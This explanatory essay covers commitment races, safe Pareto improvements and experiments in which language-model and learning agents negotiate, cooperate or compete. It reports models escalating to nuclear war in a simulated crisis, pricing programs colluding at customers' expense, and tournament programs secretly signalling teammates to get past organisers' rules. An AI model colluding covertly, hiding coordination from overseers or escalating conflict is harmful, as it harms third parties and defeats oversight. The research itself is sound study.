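A commenter had argued that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even if the rock can't respond. If agents generally refuse, there is less reason to become one. The author thought this might be a better account than the original, but was less sure that races would end fairly. This leaves the narrower claim that graded penalties can prevent a disaster when both sides have already committed and their demands overlap slightly.

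The claim about time pressure also depends on the environment. An agent that has to run a huge simulation to learn about another can easily put off running it. But if A and B are neighbours, A can send B proof of its commitment at any moment, which ends B's time to think without knowing about it. B could refuse to open messages, and if A knows this, A gains nothing by committing first. Drivers in a game of chicken could wear blindfolds for the same reason, though they could still crash if both did.

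### Why better reasoning may not be enough

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has argued that even very capable agents might fail in commitment races, because an agent can be excellent at solving problems alone, or at getting a group to pursue a shared interest, without being good at these races. He also doubts that there is one correct decision theory that all advanced agents would adopt, at least in time for the decisions that matter. Two agents could then each reason well by their own standards and still make incompatible demands.

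Letting agents read each other's code doesn't remove the problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting, which happens only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Slot both choose | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
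| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each person submits a program that can read the other's. The first person thinks the second may well submit a program that asks for Slot 2 but yields to any program that always chooses Slot 1. The best reply to that is a program that always chooses Slot 1. If the only other possibility is a program that always chooses Slot 2, insisting on Slot 1 is worthwhile if the chance of facing the yielding program is above one third, because 3 × 1/3 equals the 1 point that Slot 2 guarantees. If the second person reasons the same way, both programs insist and nobody meets, even though each program could read the other, because its author had already written it to ignore what it read.

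The earlier programs that cooperated after finding a proof were playing the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is an obvious target for both sides. Here each side prefers a different good outcome, so being able to verify a deal doesn't determine which deal to verify.

A research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026 points to the delay between when an agent makes a commitment and when others can see it. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other's proved incompatible, but an opponent that saw this promise could safely demand more, so each AI might prefer a commitment that it can't withdraw. Anyone judging an environment should therefore find out how long a commitment stays hidden from other agents.

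### Replacing the fight with something less destructive

Agents that can't count on making compatible demands might still agree in advance on what happens when their demands clash. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert.

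Each country appoints a representative, who can use the army to demand the desert or only to defend the country's existing borders. If both demand the desert, they fight a war and each country gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could also leave their armies at home and send their leaders to make the demand. If the leaders clash, they do no harm and each country gets 1. But a country without an army ready could be invaded, so neither would disarm alone.

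The countries therefore instruct both representatives to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before. If they play it the same way, they will clash whenever they would have gone to war, but the clash will be harmless. The countries don't have to predict how often their representatives will clash or agree on who should get the desert.

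In the one equilibrium where both representatives behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out in one case in 16, and each country gets 0.75 on average. Replacing those wars with harmless clashes raises that average to 1.

The second instruction is essential. Suppose A and B agree to replace their fight with a lottery that gives A everything with probability 0.6. A clash is then worth 60 to A and 40 to B instead of 50 and 30. If B bargained with this in mind, it would never give in to a demand for 68, because that would leave it 32 when a clash is worth 40. The lottery would change their bargaining positions, and both would hold out for more. They have to choose their demands as if a real fight would follow and learn only afterwards that it won't. If each then binds itself 80 percent of the time, as before, their demands still clash 64 percent of the time,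 but each gains 10 units on average instead of 3.6.

A *surrogate goal* can make threats less harmful in a similar way. An agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new and unimportant, such as a stack of blank paper, than about the agent's real goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then do best to threaten the paper. The successor gives in exactly as often as it would have without the surrogate goal, so the threatener loses nothing. If someone carries out a threat, they destroy the paper and leave the real goal unharmed.

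Both these schemes and commitment races require agents to bind themselves, so an environment that allows such a race often provides part of the remedy too. Some versions don't require agents to have full access to each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain actions. But finding a suitable replacement can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes much easier if the players can invent new actions and choose what outcomes they lead to.

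### Whether each agent would accept the replacement

A change that would benefit everyone may still fail if each agent fears that accepting it would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default way of playing. If both programs can renegotiate and their defaults would lead to a bad outcome, each proposes an outcome that is better for both. If the proposals match, they adopt that outcome. Otherwise, they play their defaults. In the scheduling example, two programs that default to different slots could switch to Slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0. Neither has to make its default less demanding, and each still plays its default against a program that doesn't renegotiate.

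DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to lose by using such a program, provided it is sure others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. But the agents' proposals have to match, which may bring the original problem back. A might want to replace the fight with a 65–35 lottery, while B insists on 55–45. Both agents would prefer either lottery to fighting, but each has a reason to hold out for its own.

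Their partial solution is for each program to announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome both accept. Under a further assumption of the same kind about punishment, each agent can add a fallback that gives the other no more than it would have got by giving in completely, so offering it doesn't reward stubbornness. If both offer it, each is guaranteed at least what it would get in its worst Pareto-optimal outcome.

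That guarantee may save very little. Suppose A can demand at most 68 and B at most 48. Then A is guaranteed 52 and B is guaranteed 32, which saves only 4 of the 20 units that a fight would destroy. If either could demand the whole surplus, the guarantee would save nothing. It saves much more when fighting is far worse than surrendering. If each side lost 25 units in a fight instead of 10, the same guarantee would save 34 of the 50 units. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents with such programs can still get no more than this minimum.

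All three did this work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose 2026 agenda lists several of the work's weak points. The proofs assume that agents commit independently, so they don't yet cover an agent that broadcasts its commitment to influence others. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold in that case. The agents must also be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded in situations that never arose. Finally, the published program offers its fallback too freely, which could encourage others to bargain harder. The Center thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it.

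### What the agents must settle before they make demands

Agents must adopt a replacement for fighting, such as a lottery, before they commit to their demands. If A has already bound itself to wage a real war whenever B refuses 68, it can't accept a lottery later, even if both would prefer one. The order may matter even more for surrogate goals. An agent that fixes its demands first, knowing that any threat will target something it doesn't care about, has little reason to moderate them. If it adopts the surrogate goal first, whoever sets the demands has something to lose.

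The agents also need to agree on what "the same demands as before" means. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent demands 60 percent whether or not its opponent accepts the replacement, but it might have demanded only 50 percent if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. In that case, the prospect of a harmless clash has made it greedier, and a real fight is more likely if the opponent does refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether a fair scheme has to compare the agent's demand with the one it makes when the opponent refuses, or with the one it would have made if it had known about the refusal in advance.

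The environment must also let agents replace the fight. As with a merger, this takes more moves than "share" and "attack". A lottery also needs a way to hold the loser to the result. To use a simulation instead, the agents must set aside enough energy to run it before talks use up what they have.

But they don't have to settle everything or agree on what is fair. An agent that feels it must commit at once can still demand 68 and add one exception: it will accept a less destructive substitute for the fight if the other side does too and neither raises its demands because of it. Writing that exception takes much less thought than finding the right demand, and the agent can do it before it knows anything about its opponent.

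## Run the test on artificial agents

Researchers can put programs in the environment hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, which they can't do with states. They often use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these can negotiate in ordinary English.

But a failed negotiation looks much the same whatever caused it. If two programs play A and B and don't agree within five minutes, they may have been unwilling to, because at least one preferred the fight to anything on offer. They may have been unable to find a good division however long they talked. Or they may have run out of time. To tell these apart, a tester should hold the payoffs fixed and change only the time limit, what the agents know about it, or what talking uses up. Changing the payoffs is a separate test of willingness.

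| What the tester changes | Likely explanation if many more pairs then agree |
|---|---|
| Gives the agents much longer | They were willing and able, but short of time |
| Keeps the same clock but shows the time left | They had enough time but used it badly |
| Keeps the same clock but makes messages quicker | Talking used up the time |
| Keeps the same clock but makes agreement worth more | Some agents were unwilling |

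If none of these changes helps, the agents are probably unable to negotiate, or there was nothing to agree on. The tester can rule out the second possibility in advance by working out the bargaining range.

### Negotiating against a clock

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar ran a test close to this design in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026). Two copies of a language model played a hiring manager and a job candidate who had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date and holiday. Each had a private table of points and could leave at any time for another offer worth 4,500 points.

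The tables leave plenty of room for a deal. Ten days of holiday give the candidate 4,000 points and take only 1,200 from the manager, while the reverse is true of the earliest start date. The best package gives the two a combined 23,800 points, compared with 9,000 from their outside offers. There are 75,000 possible packages, but the issues don't interact.

Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time a person would need to say it at 150 words a minute, and both agents knew this. In half the runs, the agents learned the time limit only at the start. In the other half, each incoming message also showed how many seconds were left. The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in November 2025.

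| Time allowed | Deals when agents heard the limit once | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All runs | 4% (12 of 300) | 32% (97 of 300) |

For an offer of the same value, the odds that the other agent accepted it were more than six times higher with a countdown than without one. The countdown didn't make the agents more generous. With or without it, first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the pair, and the pairs used about 630 words.

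Sehgal and colleagues also replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine messages. Between 98 and 100 percent of pairs then reached a deal, and in all five failures out of 500, one agent chose its outside offer. So this model was willing to agree and able to negotiate. The pairs told the time limit only once seem to have had enough turns for a deal but not used them. They exchanged 6.7 messages on average, while five were enough for 99 percent of pairs under a message limit.

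The comparison is imperfect because agents under a message limit don't have to estimate elapsed time, and a long message counts the same as a short one. Sehgal and colleagues therefore call it a diagnostic contrast rather than a matched experiment.

They also ran the clock without the delay for speech. At 15 seconds, almost no pairs agreed, even with a countdown. At 30 seconds, 1 percent agreed when told the limit once, and 84 percent agreed with a countdown. At 60 seconds, the rates were 83 and 96 percent, and from 120 seconds onwards nearly every pair agreed either way. So the countdown matters most when these agents have enough time to agree but not so much that they don't need to watch the clock.

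### Why the countdown helped

To check whether the model's difficulty came from losing track of time, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number of seconds with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. The agents saw this reminder from the first reply onwards, so it didn't tell them how much time was left. They made more deals with the reminder than with the countdown, and the difference was clearest at 360 seconds. At least part of the difficulty was therefore in responding to time pressure rather than in keeping track of time.

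In May 2026 they tried two other kinds of help on three models. One was to repeat the original time limit at every turn. The other was to tell the agents to count the words so far, convert them into seconds and subtract the result from the limit. They ran new comparison groups each time, because a company can change an online model without renaming it.

| Model | Help tested | Deals without help | Deals with this help | Deals with a countdown |
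|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeated limit | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated limit | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated limit | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little. Estimating the time had a different effect on each model. It worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but it hurt GPT-5-mini once the delay for speech was removed. GPT-5-mini then reached deals in 21, 52 and 60 percent of runs at the three time limits, compared with at least 95 percent when it was told the limit once and made no estimate. Estimating may have used up the time it was meant to save, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

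A rational agent wouldn't have needed this help. It knew the limit and the speaking rate, so it could have estimated the time left and accepted a good offer before the end. So the environment didn't prevent agreement in most of these runs. The failure came largely from the agents, though someone who saw only the 4 percent figure might blame the deadline.

### Models that think or talk for too long

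Some models had a more basic problem because the clock kept running while they generated a long chain of private reasoning before each message. GPT-5 generated about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Pairs of GPT-5 agents exchanged about 2.5 messages per negotiation and agreed in 1 percent of runs, or 3 percent with a countdown.

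Qwen3-8B, a small model, gives the cleaner comparison because its reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning off, it reached deals in 31 percent of runs. With reasoning on, it generated about 2,500 tokens per message and reached no deals without a countdown and deals in only 3 percent of runs with one. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason privately, did best of the models tested, reaching deals in 45 percent of runs without a countdown and 72 percent with one. Thinking can therefore use up the time needed to reach a deal, as in the earlier example of the delivery companies.

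Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached deals in at most 4 percent of runs under any setting. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that it was bad at this negotiation, in which case its results reveal little about how it handles time. But with reasoning off, it wrote 208 words per message, which take 83 seconds to say, so a 240-second limit leaves room for fewer than three messages. The standard version of GPT-5.1 was just as wordy and did almost as badly. Testing both models with a message limit would show whether they can't bargain or just use too many words.

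Any model that almost never reaches a deal creates the same difficulty, because a shorter clock can't lower its results any further. This also happened in a second scenario, where a start-up was hiring an animator. GPT-5.1-chat-latest never reached a deal when told the limit once, and reached one in only 3 to 5 percent of the longer negotiations with a countdown. In the main scenario, the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten models and settings.

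There was no human comparison group either. People who hear a time limit once and have no clock might also lose track of it. The students at Bilkent can't serve as that group because they divided a single budget instead of settling seven issues.

### When every word uses energy

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini et al., 2026) replaced the deadline with an energy budget. Five small language models took part in a simulated economy for up to 30 rounds. They earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. Every token they generated used energy, and an agent that reached zero shut down until another agent donated some.

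The energy a model used was

0.015 × tokens × √size

with sizes from 4 to 9. A thousand tokens thus used 30 units for the smallest models and 45 for the largest. In each round, every agent first recommended an action for everybody, including itself, and then each chose its own action. If several agents took the same job, those who answered correctly had to split the reward. Hansen and colleagues call this a collision. Discussion could help the agents avoid collisions, but it also used energy.

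They told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total energy, and ran each version five times, with and without the discussion.

| | Own energy, with discussion | Own energy, no discussion | Group energy, with discussion | Group energy, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds active, three small models (average) | 30 | 30 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Rounds active, size-8 model | 14.0 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 30.0 |
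| Rounds active, size-9 model | 5.2 | 15.6 | 10.4 | 23.6 |
| Collisions per run | 12.8 | 21.0 | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| Agents that earned more than they spent | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Without discussion, the agents survived longer but collided over jobs much more often. Discussion seems to have used more energy than it saved. In nine of the ten comparisons (five agents under two instructions), the agent earned more per unit of energy without discussion. The agents also attempted fewer hard jobs without it, perhaps because discussion had helped them plan.

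The collision figures probably exaggerate how well discussion worked, because agents that survive longer have more chances to collide. In another version, Hansen and colleagues kept the discussion but charged every model the same per token, and all five survived to the end. Collisions then averaged 19.2 per run under the selfish instruction and 20.0 under the group one, nearly as many as when nobody talked. Hansen and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of energy don't bother to avoid each other. Five active agents may also collide more than three, and separating these explanations would require keeping the number of active agents fixed.

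In the main experiment, agents donated only under the group instruction. Nearly all the donations went to the two large models, which kept running out of energy. Donations made up 29 percent of one small model's actions, and that model also shut down in some runs. No agent in this version earned more than it spent. In some selfish variants outside the main experiment, up to about 1 percent of an agent's actions were donations.

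This generosity may not have served the goal the agents were given. The largest model gained about 0.36 units of energy for each unit it used, so reviving it usually reduced the group's total energy. An agent that understood this and aimed only to maximize the total would have left the model shut down.

Reducing the number of jobs and allowing sabotage had less effect than one might expect. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, the three small models still survived all 30 rounds under the selfish instruction. When the researchers let agents use 10 units of energy to make a job worthless, one model did so four times across all the runs and the others never did. But sabotage took up an agent's action for the round, so the agent also gave up its chance to earn.

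The agents cooperated or competed because their instructions told them to, while the jobs and the energy rules stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test what rational agents would choose. It shows how a few small models responded to two goals. With only five runs of each version, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Changing how a game ends

Repeated games allow a simpler test, because the tester can keep every round's payoffs the same and change only the information agents get about when the game ends. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) does this by giving the model a fixed number of rounds in some sessions and the probability of another round in others.

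Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied that chance in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). The models played each other and ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat. The models' instructions included the ending probability and the goal of maximising their total score.

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
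|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, steady cooperation needs a continuation probability of at least 0.5, so it can hold in the first two rows but not in the third. Google's Gemini behaved roughly as the theory implies. GPT-4o-mini seems to have done the reverse, but this may only reflect how it opens games. When games end with probability 0.75 after each round, three quarters of them last only one round, so the 96 percent comes mostly from opening moves. A model that started by cooperating, retaliated against defection and ignored how long the game was likely to last would show the same increase.

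That explanation doesn't work for Gemini, since 2 percent is too low unless it defected on nearly all its opening moves. But the mix of opponents changed along with the horizon. Successful agents multiplied after each of the five phases, and by the fourth phase of the 75 percent tournament, copies of Gemini held 17 of the 24 places. GPT-4o-mini had disappeared by the third. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so a repeat with a fixed set of opponents would be useful.

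There are results on newer models for games with a known end. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds whose length the models knew. Three patterns stood out:

- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and still did so 57 percent of the time in round 10.
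- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent of the time up to round 9, but never in round 10.
- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round.

GPT-5 Nano's play matches backward induction. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation-building in Kreps and colleagues' model, where a rational player imitates a cooperative one until near the end. That could be right, but an agent that recognised the last round and reasoned no further back would play the same way.

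Claude's last-round cooperation is also ambiguous. The model may value fairness, or it may not apply the reasoning about last rounds to its own choice, which Affonso notes the experiment can't rule out. The sample prompt in the paper includes the points and the history but no instruction for the model to maximise its own score. If the model puts some value on the other player's points, cooperating at the end isn't a mistake. A tester could separate the two explanations by asking the model which move would earn it the most points and comparing its answer with its move.

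In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a medium-sized model contributed more when the end was uncertain than when it was fixed. But when it knew that a round was the last, it still contributed its usual amount in nearly every setting. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that models built for reasoning came closer to defecting throughout games with a finite end, while some chat models kept cooperating. Both results fit the suspicion that better reasoners can cooperate less when they know when a game will end, although Claude Opus 4.6 is a clear exception.

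A result on one model may not hold for its successor. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but was 48 percent for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Someone judging a particular case should test the exact version that will be used.

It is also easy to misjudge what agents know about a game's length. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had compared its models with rational players who know when the game will end. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts showed only the current round number, not the total. The models cooperated about 90 percent of the time through round 15, but backward induction couldn't have applied to them because they didn't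 know which round was last.

### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne also tested deadlines in a setting with far more choices. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Twelve crises had a stated deadline and nine were open-ended, although those stopped after 40 turns.

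GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline. Half the games with a deadline ended within two turns of it. In one of them, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. The simulation's random accidents turned that campaign into all-out war.

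This doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, although it looks like strong evidence that they make conflict worse. The time limits belonged to particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the stakes changed along with the time limit. Payne acknowledges this in a footnote, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across stories for the time limit to be the main cause. With so few games, it is hard to be sure. Running each story with and without its deadline would be a much better test.

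No model chose any of the eight listed concessions. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may have made it easier for models to escalate than to give in. But every game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance. If winning is all that counts, the game is strictly competitive and there is no joint gain to share. A refusal to concede is then not evidence that the models would refuse a deal that benefited both sides. Payne's instructions also described broader national interests, so the models may have seen more at stake than winning. Even so, a test of cooperation should make any joint gain explicit.

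### Learning over a million rounds

Pricing programs are the best-known example of artificial agents that seem to cooperate after enough practice. Two firms selling similar products would both profit from high prices, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that two simple learning programs could arrive at high prices in a simulated market without any instruction to do so. (This is cooperation between the firms, at the expense of their customers.)

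The programs took about a million periods to learn to cooperate. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) explains why their method, called Q-learning, is so slow. Each program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price will be after each combination of recent prices. With 15 possible prices per firm, there are 225 combinations and 15 choices after each, or 3,375 entries, and the program updates only one per period. Trying every entry 20 times would take only 67,500 periods. But a program can't learn to cooperate with a rival that is still setting prices at random, because that rival doesn't reward or punish anything the program does. Most of the learning therefore happens only after the experimenting dies down.

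If prices change once an hour, a million periods last 114 years. Frick tried newer algorithms in the same kind of market. These algorithms adjust their estimates for many similar prices at once and explore more selectively, and they could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or just under six years. A better learning method can therefore cut the time needed by a factor of twenty, so when agents fail to cooperate in the time available, the cause may be how they learn rather than the environment.

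High prices don't prove that the programs have reached an agreement that neither would gain by breaking. In 36 percent of cases in Frick's simulations, punishments made it unprofitable to undercut the rival for one period. In the other 64 percent, the programs kept prices high even though undercutting would have been profitable, usually by a few hundredths of a percent.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether punishment explains the original Q-learning results. They turned off learning in the trained programs and tested how the programs responded to undercutting. The programs' punishments deterred only a kind of undercutting that no profit-maximiser would choose. Prices stayed high because neither program tried the kinds that would have been profitable. When the researchers paired programs from separate training runs, coordination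 fell by 80 percent. The habits each program had learned with one partner didn't carry over to others.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. Q-learning programs can lock in high prices when they stop experimenting before they have finished learning. With more time to experiment, they might have learned to undercut each other. So a tester who finds cooperation after long training should let one agent try a profitable defection, and also pair it with partners it has not trained with.

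These simulations also understate how much most agents would lose while practicing. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out that if researchers judge a program only by where it ends up, it can experiment without penalty. A real firm would lose money on each bad price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. For agents with a fixed energy budget, a fair test would deduct the energy used in every practice round, and two programs that need 50,000 rounds to learn to cooperate may then have no energy left to share.

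## Choose the rules: environments built to block or allow cooperation

The agents in these tests couldn't change their environment, but somebody had designed it. Armies, competition authorities and tournament organisers have also set rules to stop people or programs from cooperating. Such rules often fail because the parties can cooperate in ways the rule-makers can't see or didn't expect.

### Truces in the trenches

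On the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers often avoided killing the enemy opposite them. In one sector, the two sides left each other alone from eight to nine every morning. A German soldier remembered a British gun that fired at the same spot at seven every evening. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this "live and let live" system in a 1980 book, using diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions.

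Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), argued from this evidence that the opposing units were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each unit gained by weakening the enemy in case a major battle came, but both preferred quiet to a steady exchange of fire. They also faced each other long enough to retaliate, often with two or three shots for every one they received. A battalion left the front line about every eight days, but it explained the local arrangements to its replacement.

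The generals saw the war as close to zero-sum. The Allied command thought equal losses helped its side, because Germany would run out of men first. General Horace Smith-Dorrien warned his divisional commanders about "live and let live" as early as 5 December 1914, according to Reason magazine. The armies court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken truces became rare. But unspoken ones continued, because headquarters couldn't tell whether a soldier had missed on purpose. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters wanted proof that it had patrolled.

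Then the British command began ordering raids, attacks by 10 to 200 men to kill or capture soldiers in an enemy trench. Headquarters could always check that a raid had happened, because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the next attack would come. Headquarters could also set the size of the retaliation, so front-line units could no longer keep it small. Axelrod thinks the raids destroyed the truces, although the British had started raiding mainly to show their French allies that they were doing their part.

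Raids worked where bans had failed because raids were hard to fake. One soldier wrote a short story about what faking one would take. In it, British troops ordered to bring back a prisoner or a corpse arrange for the Germans to give them a dead body, and in return call off the real raid.

The raids also killed many soldiers. According to the Canadian War Museum's *Canada and the First World War*, many officers believed raiding kept the troops alert and aggressive, but the men often found it terrifying and pointless.

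It is less certain how much the raids explain. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, point out that Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. Most of the front was not under truce even before raiding increased. Ashworth himself largely explains this by the difference between elite and ordinary units, since truces were overwhelmingly between ordinary ones. Truces also broke down because of tunnelling under enemy trenches or friction between the infantry and other troops on the same side.

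Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, goes further and argues that most of these soldiers weren't in a prisoner's dilemma at all, because holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. In that case, restraint was worthwhile even if they didn't expect to keep facing the same enemy, and the truces are poor evidence for the theory of repeated games. But raids would still have ended the truces, because soldiers under orders to attack could no longer choose to hold fire. Many soldiers also predicted this effect before the raids began. The claim that raids broke truces is therefore better supported than Axelrod's account of why the truces existed. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar sectors with and without frequent raids, which is difficult because commanders didn't choose where to raid at random.

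### Rewarding betrayal

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many competition authorities try to break up cartels by offering *leniency*, which spares a member some or all of its punishment if it confesses early. The United States began such a programme in 1978 and widened it in 1993 so that a firm could qualify even after an investigation had started. Only one firm in each cartel can qualify under the US programme, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

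Suppose leniency raises the payoff for defecting alone in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 7. The earlier formula then gives a minimum continuation probability for steady cooperation of (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or about 0.67, up from 0.5.

But the same reward makes it easier for the firms to take turns betraying each other. Each would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation, and the arrangement holds at a continuation probability of about 0.17 instead of 0.25. So a carelessly designed reward could encourage agents to stage betrayals. Real leniency is safer because it cancels a penalty instead of paying a prize, and because a confession exposes the cartel. But since it only cancels a penalty, it is worth little to a firm that doesn't expect anyone to discover the cartel.

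Nobody can count the cartels that stay secret, so it is hard to measure how well leniency works. An effective programme should first bring more cartels to light, as members rush to confess, and later fewer, as firms stop forming them. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested a model of cartel behaviour on all the US cases brought over 20 years, and the results were consistent with both better detection and better deterrence. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme had made collusion harder, although his data end in 2003, soon after an important reform. In laboratory experiments, leniency has generally reduced the number of cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

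The number of confessions is also hard to interpret. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in its mostly wealthy member countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. Perhaps fewer firms were forming cartels, or cartel members no longer thought confessing was worthwhile. Linklaters' *Leniency is back*, a July 2025 post on the law firm's blog, reports that applications are rising again, partly because authorities have tried to make leniency more attractive.

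Leniency also requires someone who has an agreement to confess. If two pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any contact between their owners, there is no agreement to report. The authorities would have to look for the high prices instead, or change what the programs can observe about each other.

### Programs that recognised their teammates

The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its researchers had won a new version of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament with programs that colluded instead of competing. Every program played every other one, and the highest total score won. The organisers added random errors that sometimes reversed a program's chosen move. They also invited researchers to submit more than one program.

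Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how the Southampton team's programs coordinated. The programs couldn't send messages, so each began with a fixed sequence of moves that its teammates would recognise. One program in each team was the leader. After the opening moves, ordinary members always cooperated with the leader, while the leader defected against them. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against programs outside the team.

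The sacrifice raised the leader's score a lot. If a leader and a teammate spend 15 of their 200 rounds recognising each other, the leader can get 5 points in each of the other 185, ignoring random errors. That gives the leader 925 points over those rounds, compared with 555 if both cooperate. Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, and the winning leader scored 13 percent more than the best outside program.

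The organisers gave each program its own score, as if each were a separate competitor. But the researchers needed only one of their programs to win and didn't care if the others lost. This shared interest didn't come from the scoring, so the organisers couldn't remove it by changing the payoffs of a single game.

The 2005 tournament limited each institution to 20 programs, but Southampton again won the event with random errors, this time by 5 percent. Others proposed repeating the tournament and removing weak programs along the way, so that a leader would lose the teammates that had given up points to help it. Rogers and colleagues tested this in simulations with 18 rival programs and errors in a tenth of the moves. The table shows how often a member of the team won.

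| Size of team | One tournament | High scorers multiply after each tournament | Lowest total score so far drops out | Lowest score in latest tournament drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 61% | 77% | 46% |
| 3 | 86% | 77% | 100% | 49% |
| 5 | 96% | 94% | 100% | 55% |

Removing the program with the lowest total so far made the team stronger, because the team's members weren't the weakest programs. Random errors kept disrupting cooperation between their rivals, which retaliated for unintended defections. Teammates ignored the errors and gained more by cooperating with each other than they gave up to the leader. In simulated teams of three or more, even the average member outscored every rival, so judging teams by their average score wouldn't have stopped them either.

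It is hard to block secret signals between programs without also blocking ordinary reciprocity. If an organiser hid the programs' moves from each other, no program could tell whether its opponent was returning its cooperation. Someone judging a contest between programs should therefore find out who entered them and whether any share an owner.

### Rules that give agreement more time

Someone who wants A and B to agree can use the staged transfers or safe Pareto improvements described in earlier sections. Changing what happens if the talks end without a deal, or giving the agents more time and energy to negotiate, may also help, though each of these changes has drawbacks.

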